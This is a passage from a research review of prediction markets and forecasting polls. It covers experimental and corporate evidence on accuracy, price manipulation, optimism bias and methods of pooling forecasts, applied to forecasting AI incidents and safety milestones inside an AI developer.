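In a double auction with eight outcomes, three traders have to divide their attention among eight contracts. Trades fell from 5.0 a minute in the simple task to 2.6 in the complex one, although the complex task had more contracts. About 46% of the trades in the complex task were in the two busiest contracts and 8% in the two quietest. The traders even missed profits that required no private information. The chance of three tails is 32% and the chance of three heads is 5.3%, whatever the order of the coins, yet prices in the double auction were further from those probabilities than the forecasts from any other mechanism. In the poll, each student has to consider every outcome, and with a market scoring rule, one person can correct several prices at once without waiting for someone to trade with.

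Competition also gives traders a reason to hide what they know. Healy and colleagues counted participants who first moved the forecast away from the full-information answer and later towards it, as they might if they were trying to mislead the others and then profit. They found 14 in the double auction, 12 in pari-mutuel betting, 5 under the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll, where everyone receives the same payment, so nobody gains from another participant's mistake.

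Averaging also protects the poll against a single bad answer, whereas under a market scoring rule the last trader sets the forecast. In the complex task, the last individual answer in the poll had a worse-than-average error in 21 of the 32 periods, but the group's final average had one in only 8.

The poll's advantage over the double auction may come partly from its subsidy. The organisers subsidised the poll and the market scoring rule, at an average of 26 cents per person per period in the simple task and 35 cents in the complex one, but not the double auction or pari-mutuel betting. In the complex task, nobody traded in 9 of the 32 pari-mutuel periods. But the subsidy can't be the whole explanation, because the subsidised market scoring rule had the largest error in the simple task.

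A company that copied the poll would face two problems that the students did not. The three students had equal standing, but colleagues who recognise the boss's view in the first average may drift towards it over the next four rounds. Keeping individual answers anonymous would help, though less so in a group of three. The shared payment also gives each person less incentive as the group grows. In a group of twenty, changing one answer moves the average by only a twentieth as much, so an employee can skip the research and still collect almost the full reward. Healy and colleagues point out that even in theory their poll has equilibria in which people's answers contain almost no information.

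Other experimenters have found the opposite ranking. In *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, participants each knew part of the information needed to calculate an asset's value, and double auction prices were clearly more accurate than the mean and median of their estimates. That task resembles the simple coin more than the eight-outcome one, since everyone was valuing a single asset. The experiment also compared the auction with plain averages, not with a poll whose members could revise their answers. An ordinary market may therefore be a good choice for one well-defined question, even in a small group, while the case for a poll is strongest when the questions are linked.

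### Who knows what, and who trades when

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, varied the market scoring rule and how they distributed information among traders. Markets were more accurate when people traded in a fixed sequence than when anyone could trade at any time. It made no significant difference whether people typed in a probability or bought contracts, so an organiser can choose whichever form staff find easier.

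Traders may hold back information when their clues are worth more in combination. For example, suppose an incident will happen only if a model can exploit a certain software flaw and a customer runs that software, and each has an independent 50% chance. An engineer knows whether the model can exploit the flaw, and an account manager knows whether the customer runs the software. If the organiser uses b = 100 and opens the market at the correct 25%, the first to trade can expect to earn $21.6. The second can expect $34.7 once the first has revealed their clue. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and the manager using the market may see no useful price until the last hour.

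In the markets with a fixed sequence, Jian and Sami found that information came out more slowly and traders delayed more when clues complemented one another in this way. They did not find the extra bluffing that theory predicts. A safety team could easily adopt a fixed sequence by giving each member a day to update the forecast.

Staff forecasting an AI incident may feel unable to give an exact probability, unlike traders betting on a coin with known odds. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, studied traders who have imprecise beliefs and dislike betting on unknown odds. They showed in theory, and confirmed in an experiment, that contracts which pool information well among traders with exact beliefs can fail to do so among these traders. They also found that the opening price can influence how much information the market pools, which is another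 reason to choose it carefully. Staff may also disagree about what counts as an incident, whereas laboratory traders agree on how a coin landed. If half a team counts a near miss as an incident and half does not, the price mixes forecasts of two different events, and experiments with coins or urns cannot measure how much harm that does.

### Traders who want the price to be wrong

Price manipulation means trading to mislead the people who read the price, without trying to change the event itself. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders received a bonus that rose with the market price. They bid more, but prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept.

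Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added observers who knew only the prices and had to forecast what the assets were worth. The prices reflected only part of the traders' information but still improved the observers' forecasts significantly. When some traders had a stake in what the observers believed, they tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

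In theory, a manipulator can even make a market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model traders who are unsure what price a manipulator wants. Traders can discount the manipulator's average bias, and well-informed traders can profit from the unpredictable remainder, so more people become informed.

How much this helps inside a company depends on the stakes. Suppose an employee believes an incident has a 10% chance but wants a release to go ahead, and pushes the price from 10% to 5% in a market with b = 100. The trade costs $69.3 up front, but the employee expects to lose only about $2 on it, which is trivial compared with a release bonus. A colleague who also believes 10% can expect to gain the same $2 by moving the price back. The colleague must also be willing to reverse what may be a senior person's trade, and to do so under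 their own name if trades are visible. The laboratory traders had no careers at stake, so their readiness to correct a manipulator may not carry over to a workplace.

In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), participants played managers who could base a decision on market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were in the market, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. An organiser might therefore improve decisions, without changing the price, by showing managers that no trader had an outside interest.

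*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports an experiment suggesting that manipulation may be less of a problem in markets with conditional contracts than theory implies. If so, an organiser may not need to randomise decisions to deter it, and a manager would decide better by following the prices than by deciding partly at random.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

Laboratory studies usually include only a handful of markets, so they could easily miss a moderate effect of manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a public platform with around 10,000 active users at the time. The topics included politics, wars, sport and the speed of AI development. Users traded in the platform's own currency, which they could turn into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly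 chose to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. No trade could cost more than the equivalent of $2.

The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices in the raised and lowered markets. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the effect of a single uninformed trade lasted two months. Earlier work had suggested that other traders would quickly undo such shocks. When the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, the effect vanished within around 20 minutes.

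Rasooly and Rozzi's model gives two reasons why prices might not recover. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk. In a simulation of 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their opinions, the market undid only about 40% of a five-point shock. Second, people learn from prices. Suppose a colleague privately estimates a probability of 4%, sees that someone has pushed the price from 4% to 9%, and gives the price 40% of the weight in a new estimate. The new estimate is 6%, so the colleague will not push the price all the way back to 4%. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger shock would have seemed less credible and faded more.

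Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Market characteristic | Shock undone after a week if Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The question was also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

These differences fit the model, but most are only weakly significant, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign the characteristics at random. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had an average of 56 traders, only 37% of the shock had faded after a week.

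In a follow-up that began in December 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether real money would help prices recover. They moved prices by four points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. Where they had raised the price, it stayed higher on average on every day they measured, which was just under a week. Recovery looked faster than in the main experiment, but these markets also tended to be more active. Among markets with recent trading, recovery was 43% with real money and 51% without, so real money made no clear difference.

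An internal market on an AI incident would probably have few traders, long quiet periods and no outside forecast of the same event. Shocks lasted longest under these conditions. The organiser could run a separate poll and show its result beside the price, so that traders have something to compare the price with. Making the market deeper is a less certain remedy because, although it makes manipulation more expensive, Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that it also makes a given shock more expensive for cautious colleagues to undo.

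Rare events remain largely untested. The limit on cost excluded many Manifold markets with prices near 0% or 100%, and in Healy's complex task even the least likely outcome started at about 5%. If an incident had a 2% chance, a manipulator who wanted a release to go ahead would aim to move the price to about 1%, and few readers would notice the change. With b = 100, a colleague who knew the chance was 2% could expect to gain 39 cents by correcting the price.

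## The accuracy of prediction markets inside companies

Company prediction markets show how staff trade on events that affect their own work, whereas participants in laboratory markets have no projects to defend or managers to please. However, an experimenter can calculate how good the forecasts could have been, which nobody can do from company records. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed the largest such markets they knew of, at Google, Ford and a producer of basic materials that they call Firm X. Their 2013 draft gives more detailed figures and identifies Firm X as Koch Industries. Cowgill helped to start Google's markets before becoming an economist, so he is not a neutral observer.

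| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
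| Mechanism | Order book | LMSR | LMSR |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | Draw for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Firm X is the closest match to a small safety team. It had about nine trades per market, compared with 62 at Ford and 262 at Google. A third of Google's markets were on subjects such as films, which the organisers included to keep people interested. Even so, only about 5% of the permanent employees and interns in the Google data used in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) ever traded. Asterisk's figure of 20% must come from a different count.

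### How much better than the experts?

Ford employs specialists to forecast each model's weekly sales, and few of the traders could see those forecasts. The specialists issued each forecast 11 days before the week began, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared it with the market's forecast at that moment.

Google and Firm X had no official forecasts of this kind. Before opening a market on, say, the number of Gmail users, Google's organisers asked the product manager to divide the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of those ranges serves as the manager's forecast. Firm X did the same for some questions. For others, it asked an expert to choose a threshold that the result had an even chance of exceeding. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared these forecasts with prices from the first day of trading.

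| Expert forecast | Comparisons | Market's mean squared error against the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, official sales forecast | 78 | 26% lower | 0.104 |
| Google, ranges for demand | 257 | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
| Firm X, ranges for economic figures | 1,330 | 8% lower | 0.002 |
| Firm X, thresholds for economic figures | 748 | 9% lower | 0.002 |

Mean squared error is the average squared gap between forecast and result, so these percentages are larger than the reductions in the typical miss. At Ford, a 26% cut would shrink a typical miss of 1,000 cars to about 860. At Firm X, the typical miss shrank by only 4% or 5%.

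The Ford comparison is the most demanding because the company uses the official forecast to plan production. It is also the least certain, since two equally good methods would produce a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. Google's result looks much firmer, but its 257 comparisons come from 52 markets, so they aren't independent. Google's traders could also see the ranges, so they knew the product manager's opinion before they traded.

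The Ford data suggest that managers should keep their expert forecasters when they introduce a prediction market. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted actual sales to the market and expert forecasts together, the market forecast received a weight of 0.67 and the expert forecast 0.38, so each contained information the other lacked.

### Calibration

Yes-or-no contracts at Google and Firm X were roughly calibrated. In both companies, contracts priced below 20% paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, and those priced higher paid out slightly less often. The pattern was stronger at Google. Based on the average relationship there, a contract priced at 80% would pay out about 72% of the time, and one priced at 20% about 26% of the time. Cowgill and colleagues wrote in a 2009 abstract that the market underpriced rare events. This is a problem for anyone who wants warning of incidents,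 because underpricing makes rare events look less likely than they are.

Ford's markets on new features did much worse. Each contract paid out if a focus group showed enough interest in a feature, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car, at a given price. Every market opened at 50%. Features that staff disagreed about stayed near that price, but almost none of them drew enough interest from a focus group. The opening price doesn't fully explain the error, because it remained after 25, 50 and 100 trades. After about two weeks, Ford began settling these markets by their own final prices instead of by focus groups, so nobody can tell whether the traders would have improved.

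Google's traders were also reluctant to bet against outcomes. They could not sell a contract they didn't own, but they could buy a full set of contracts on a question for one unit of the play currency and sell the ones they thought were overpriced. Few did so promptly. Cowgill and colleagues found 1,747 moments when anyone could have made a certain profit by selling every outcome, and only 495 when anyone could have done so by buying every outcome. These opportunities usually lasted about two minutes. On average, contracts cost 1.5 percentage points more than they paid out.

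Traders also overestimated the chance of middling results. The table covers the Google markets that divided the possible results into five ranges, from best to worst for the company.

| Outcome for Google | Average price | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 24% | 27% |
| Second | 27% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 18% |
| Fourth | 21% | 18% |
| Worst | 16% | 24% |

Only the error for the middle range is too large to be explained by chance. But a manager who relied on these prices to prepare for the worst result would have seen it 50% more often than expected.

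### Optimism

The largest bias in Google's markets was in favour of good news. In yes-or-no markets where one answer was clearly better for the company, the better answer traded at an average of 46% and came true 20% of the time. These averages count every trade equally, so the busiest of the 50 markets affect them most. For comparison, Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet 65% of the time.

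Cowgill and Zitzewitz separated the markets by subject and allowed for the other biases:

| Subject at Google | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points (could be chance) |
| External news | 42 | −11 points (underpriced) |

Traders were too optimistic about the outcomes that Google's own staff controlled. Firm X's markets were about events outside the company and showed almost no overall optimism. Traders in Ford's feature markets may also have been too optimistic, but an optimistic bet there always meant buying, so a general preference for buying would produce the same pattern. The published abstract mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

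Some employees may have bid up their own projects to impress managers, whose intranet home page showed the prices. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. The friends tended to be optimistic, and the members seemed to be too, though the members' result could be due to chance. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) raises the possibility that staff who know of a problem also bias the price by saying nothing.

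Other evidence points to honest misjudgement. New employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were more optimistic than long-serving ones, perhaps because they mistook deadlines for forecasts. Mood seems to have mattered too. After a day on which Google's shares rose by 2%, traders overpriced good outcomes by about 4 points more than usual, and the effect was gone a day later. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the overall bias, since Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

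The optimism faded with experience. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that it began at about 21 points and reached zero after nearly two years, by which time Google had run about 180 markets. Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimists and made money from them. Only 36% of Google's traders came back the next quarter, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Firm X kept 97% of its traders from one period to the next, but it had little bias to remove.

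Traders in Google's markets still sometimes predicted bad news. For six quarters in a row, the company failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail. An executive told a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter.

### Colleagues who sit together

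A price that combines many opinions is more accurate than one person's guess partly because individual errors cancel out. *Crowd Prediction Systems* notes that this works in the ideal case where the errors are independent. The errors of Google's traders were not fully independent.

Cowgill and colleagues combined the trading records with the exact locations of employees' desks. For each trade, they checked whether the buyer or the seller sat closer to coworkers who had already bet on that outcome. Having such a coworker 10 feet away made a person 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. The similarity in trading weakened with distance, and people on different floors traded no more alike than people in different cities. Working relationships had a smaller effect, and friendships had no clear effect.

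Opinions probably spread between people who sat near each other. Google's US staff changed desks about every 90 days, which let the researchers compare traders with their past, present and future neighbours. People traded like those who sat near them at the time or had done so three months earlier, but not much like those who would sit near them three months later. If Google had simply seated like-minded people together, they would probably have traded like their future neighbours too. However, many of the questions were peripheral to the traders' jobs, and people may rely less on chance conversation when a forecast concerns their main work.

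A standard formula shows what shared opinions cost. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters.

| Forecasters | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

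If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 forecasters to 200 adds almost nothing. The Google study measured how similar people's trades were, not their errors, so we can't use it to tell which column applies. Neighbours may also agree because one has told the other something true. This improves the price, but the organiser should still count them as one source.

An organiser can improve accuracy more by choosing people from different places than by inviting more people. If twenty employees sit five to a room, and their forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each room and none between rooms, they are equivalent to 6.7 independent forecasters. Ten people from ten different rooms are equivalent to ten. A safety team whose members sit together and read the same evaluations may be equivalent to only two or three.

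### Hewlett-Packard and Intel

*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes 12 markets that ran at Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, each with 7 to 26 active traders. Most traders came from marketing and finance, and the organisers chose them because they were likely to know different things. About five people from the company's research laboratories joined each market to increase trading, although they knew little about the products. One market forecast the staff bonus and the others forecast monthly sales, usually three months ahead.

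Traders received a small amount of cash and some contracts, each tied to one of eight to ten ranges of sales. They bought and sold the contracts through an order book, and each contract on the correct range paid $1. Trading lasted a week and took place only at lunchtime and outside office hours, because managers didn't want it to interrupt work. Eight of the markets could be compared with an official company forecast.

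| Market | Active traders | Error of official forecast | Error of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, November 1996 | 26 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
| Product B, January 1997 | 20 | 59.5% | 55.7% |
| Product C, May 1997 | 21 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| Product D, May 1997 | 21 | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| Product B, May 1997 | 21 | 29.7% | 24.5% |
| Product C, June 1997 | 24 | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| Product D, June 1997 | 24 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
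| Product E, June 1997 | 24 | 28.3% | 24.9% |

The market was closer than the official forecast six times out of eight, but often only slightly. Its average error was 19.8%, against 22.0% for the official forecast. When the official forecast was badly wrong, the market was too, which suggests that nobody in the group knew what was about to happen to sales. Chen and Plott heard that staff had used the trading to prepare some of the official forecasts, so the comparison may understate the market's value. But the company also used the official forecasts to set quotas and pay, so they may not have been its best guesses.

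The prices were better at predicting whether the official forecast would be too high or too low. In all eight cases, the market put the probability of the correct side above 50%, though in one case it was only 54%. These cases are weaker evidence than eight separate events would be, because six of them came from two weeks of trading.

Chen and Plott also tested whether the full set of probabilities matched the results of all 12 markets, and found no significant mismatch. With so few results, the test provides little evidence about calibration. The largest gap between expected and actual frequencies was 17 percentage points, and a gap would have had to reach about 38 points to be significant. Two of the three smallest markets had 12 traders each and missed by about half, while the third had seven and missed by only 10%, so these markets don't establish how many traders are needed.

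Intel ran a long field test of a different mechanism, which adapted pari-mutuel betting to ranges of sales (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation*). Its forecasts were most accurate for the near future and for products that Intel sold directly. According to the 2014 working paper, they beat the official forecast 59% of the time. If that share refers to the 46 forecasts that Cowgill and Zitzewitz count in the Intel test, the mechanism won 27 times and lost 19. A mechanism that was only as good as the official forecast would do at least that well by chance about 15% of the time.

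The results at Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Firm X show that a few dozen well-chosen people can match or slightly beat a company's usual forecasts of ordinary business quantities. Firm X's accuracy is especially encouraging for small teams, but its traders averaged 220 trades each and could often consult public forecasts or futures prices for the same figures.

### A market on a safety milestone

Forecasts of AI risk would lack several of these advantages. Ford's traders learned the result every week, Firm X's usually every month and Google's every quarter, but someone forecasting a rare incident may see every question resolve No for years. Sales forecasters also have a long sales history and an official forecast to beat, whereas an AI developer may have neither for incidents.

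Safety milestones resemble the project deadlines on which Google's traders were most optimistic. Recent evidence suggests that such optimism isn't limited to Google or to employees. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,150 markets on Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The typical market had nine traders besides the person asking. These markets resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The excess optimism appeared within a day of trading and arose even when the person concerned never traded, so it came largely from the other traders.

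Suppose an AI developer's staff trade on "Will the safety team finish its loss-of-control tests by 30 June?" and the price is 70%. Managers have agreed to postpone the release if the chance of finishing on time is below 60%. The table shows what chance the 70% price would imply if the market had biases of the sizes researchers have measured.

| Optimism bias | Real chance of success | Missed deadlines per 100 such markets | Expected Brier score of the price |
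|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30 | 0.210 |
| 4.4 points (personal goals on Manifold) | 66% | 34 | 0.228 |
| 10 points (Google, all subjects) | 60% | 40 | 0.250 |
| 24 points (Google, project deadlines) | 46% | 54 | 0.306 |

If the price had the same bias as Google's prices on project deadlines, managers would go ahead when they should postpone, and the price would be less accurate than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Subtracting 24 points works only for prices near the middle, since it would turn 20% into a negative number. Another way to use the Google data is to divide the odds of success by 3.4, the factor that turns 46% into 20%. This adjustment changes a price of 90% to 73% and a price of 20% to 7%.

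For the company, the good outcome is that no incident occurs. If staff were as optimistic about this as Google's staff were in yes-or-no markets, the same arithmetic implies that an incident priced at 5% would have a real chance of about 15%. None of Google's markets concerned such events, so this is only a rough illustration of how much a low price could understate the risk.

Correcting the bias requires many settled questions. If every milestone market closed at 70%, the organiser would need about 30 results for an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point bias at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 4.4-point bias would require about 870. A safety team with ten milestones a year would need about three years to detect even the larger bias, and its traders would have few chances to learn from their mistakes. The organiser could start correcting the bias sooner by checking how often the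 company has met similar deadlines and opening the market at that rate.

Lowering every price by a fixed amount may not help much either. Chen and colleagues fitted a correction to earlier Manifold markets, but it improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices mainly failed to distinguish people who would succeed from those who wouldn't. The missing information came late, much of it from the people the markets were about. Their orders accounted for 38% of the movement towards the correct answer, compared with 9% for creators' orders in markets on outside events.

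At Google, project members who traded did not reliably profit, so a safety team's bets on its own deadline may not reveal what the team knows. An organiser could instead ask the team to post a weekly list of the tests it has finished, which other staff can check and use when they trade.

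## Government forecasting programmes and the pooling of forecasts

A company that runs only a market can't tell whether a forecasting poll of the same staff would have been more accurate. Comparing the two requires asking similar people the same questions in both systems and waiting until a few hundred questions have resolved. The best evidence of this kind comes from a tournament on world events that IARPA, the agency behind DAGGRE and SciCast, ran from 2011 to 2015.

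### Markets and polls on the same questions

According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups competed to forecast the answers to about 500 questions, such as which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers with university degrees and gave them about an hour of training. Anyone who made 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate worth at least $150, regardless of accuracy.

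In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to a market or a poll, and compared the two on 261 events over two seasons. People in the market traded with play money through an order book. People in the poll worked either alone or in teams, whose members could share information but gave individual forecasts. The organisers ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in accuracy should come from the method and not from the people.

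Team polls beat the prediction market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the result for calibration. This went against the theory that markets should "always win", as Tetlock put it in Penn Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. The market beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions. Slow payouts may have put traders off these questions, and many questions about AI incidents and laws would also run for months.

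Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, required participants in a prediction market to state the probability they believed before placing each order. Combining these estimates with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders had information that their trades did not fully reflect. An organisation that already runs a market could collect the same estimates by adding one field to its order form.

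The type of market also affects accuracy. In the tournament's third season, the project randomly assigned over 1,300 people to an order book or to a market with a logarithmic market maker. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports average Brier scores over 147 questions of 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the market maker, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.024). These scores run from 0 (best) to 2, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened, which fits Hanson's argument that thin markets need a market maker. Nearly every internal market on AI would have fewer than 100 traders.

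### Who takes part

After each season, the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each group to become "superforecasters". By the fourth season it had enough superforecasters to run both a market and a set of team polls, alongside two groups of more than 400 ordinary forecasters each. The table gives Brier scores for these groups on 136 questions.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
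|---|---|---|
| Market with a market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team polls, weighted and extremised | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The choice of forecasters affected accuracy far more than the choice between a market and polls. Superforecasters reduced the error by about a fifth in both systems, although there were only 122 of them in the market and 139 in the polls. The gap between the market and the weighted polls could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Much of it disappeared when the researchers extremised the superforecasters' market prices, which lowered their score from 0.173 to 0.161. The superforecasters in the market apparently knew nearly as much as the superforecaster teams in the polls, but their prices stayed too close to 50%.

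Superforecasters were not randomly assigned to forecasting methods. Of the 107 who had that status before the fourth season and could choose, 85 chose the polls. Superforecasters could also attend workshops, and those in the polls worked together in teams, so their advantage over ordinary forecasters may not come entirely from natural skill. The researchers who made these comparisons had also designed the project's polls and pooling formulas.

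A later comparison varies both the people and the system, so their effects cannot be separated. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* gives superforecasters an average daily score of 0.135 on central bank decisions, against 0.159 for Polymarket. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts. The 1,756 daily comparisons also cover far fewer separate decisions, because each decision is counted again on every day before the meeting.

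An AI developer might want to pick its own superforecasters, since even two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, beat the whole weighted crowd of ordinary forecasters. If 1,000 people at a company took part, the top 2% would be 20 people. But skill is hard to tell from luck. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season had a correlation of 0.38 with their rankings in the next for polls, and 0.20 for markets, with over a hundred questions in each season. A standard formula for the reliability of shorter tests suggests that with a tenth as many questions, the correlation for polls would fall to about 0.06, which is close to useless for choosing people.

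### Pooling five estimates of an incident

The organiser of a poll has to choose a formula for combining the answers, and the choice can reverse a decision. Suppose five employees put the chance of an AI incident this year at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 30%, and their company will delay a release if the pooled forecast is above 5%. The company would delay the release if it used the mean, which is 8%, but not if it used the median, which is 2%.

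- The mean is 8%, so the company delays.
- The median, the middle answer, is 2%, so it goes ahead.
- The geometric mean of odds is 3.8%, so it goes ahead. To calculate it, the organiser turns each probability into log-odds, averages them and converts the average back.
- Extremising that last figure by doubling its log-odds gives 0.15%, and the release looks almost entirely safe.

The mean is above 5% because one person answered 30%. If that estimate had been 6%, the mean would have been 3.2% and the median would not have changed. The geometric mean of odds lies between the two here because it responds to ratios. A move from 1% to 2% affects it about as much as a move from 15% to 30%. None of these formulas is correct for every group, and a manager who sees the estimates first can pick the one that gives the answer they want. The organiser should therefore fix the formula before anyone sees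 the estimates.

Weighting by past accuracy can help when the differences in skill are real and the organiser has enough settled questions to measure them. In the tournament's ordinary teams, the best forecaster had about 16 times the weight of a typical one. If the employee who said 30% had 16 times the weight of each of the other four, the weighted mean would be 24.5%. If the employee who said 1% had that weight instead, it would be 2.75%. Weights that large are reasonable after hundreds of questions, but after five or ten they would mostly reflect luck. A good record on sales or elections may also be a poor guide to who understands a particular safety failure.

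Weighting by recency helps when news arrives while a question is open. The Good Judgment Project used only the most recent 20% of forecasts for ordinary teams, and the most recent 73% for the superforecasters' weighted mean. With five estimates, 20% is a single person. Using only that person's estimate would be right if it came in yesterday after a failed test and the others dated from last month, but wrong if that person had not heard about the test. A small organisation could instead ask everyone to update after important news, and pool only the answers people give afterwards.

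### When extremising goes wrong

Extremising corrects for the fact that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Imagine that a release date is a toss-up until an engineer and a lawyer each find a separate reason to expect a delay. Each reason alone makes a delay 75% likely, or 3 to 1. Somebody who knew both would put the odds at 9 to 1, which is 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 75%. The usual correction turns a pooled probability p into

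pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying its log-odds by a. With a = 2, the 75% becomes 90%.

If forecasters have the same evidence, their pooled forecast needs no correction. The Good Judgment Project estimated the exponent a from earlier seasons and used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. With a = 1.5, the 3.8% in the incident example becomes 0.78%, about a fifth of the original figure.

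The formula has a worse problem with rare events, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% even when people's shared starting point is far from 50%. Suppose everyone knows that a type of incident has a base rate of 2%, and each of five employees then finds a different, independent warning sign that raises their own estimate to 5%. Together the five signs imply a probability of about 70%. Doubling the log-odds of the average forecast would instead lower it from 5% to 0.28%, which is below the base rate.

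An organiser can avoid this by extremising away from the base rate, which moves the pooled log-odds further in the direction the staff have already moved them. In the original example, with a base rate of 2%, doubling the distance in log-odds would raise the pooled forecast from 3.8% to about 7%. The organiser still has to know the base rate and how much evidence the staff share, and may have to guess both for AI incidents.

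Pooling is most dangerous when a lone dissenter has the key fact. The employee who said 30% may have seen a failed test that the others don't know about, and they would all say about 30% if they saw it too. Or the employee may be wrong, and the chance may be 2%. The table gives the expected log score of each pooled forecast in both cases, where closer to zero is better.

| Pooled forecast | If the true chance is 2% | If the true chance is 30% |
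|---|---|---|
| Mean, 8% | −0.132 | −0.816 |
| Median, 2% | −0.098 | −1.188 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 3.8% | −0.103 | −1.009 |
| The same, extremised, 0.15% | −0.131 | −1.942 |

The extremised forecast is by far the worst if the dissenter is right. Even if the dissenter is wrong, it does worse than the median and about as badly as the mean, because its estimate of 0.15% is too low for an event with a 2% chance.

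The University of York's *Forecasting and the wisdom of crowds* describes a "skew-adjusted extremized mean", which uses the shape of the distribution of forecasts to identify small groups of better-informed people. This may work with a large crowd. With only five forecasts, no formula can distinguish a person who saw a failed test from one who misread the question, but the organiser can ask whoever gave the outlying forecast for their reasons, circulate them anonymously and run the poll again. For rare incidents, publishing an unextremised pool with the highest estimate is safer than publishing a single extremised figure.

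### The intelligence agencies' own market

While volunteers competed in the tournament, US intelligence staff had their own market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. It opened in 2010 on a classified network and used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, an average of 44 each. Several hundred people took part regularly.

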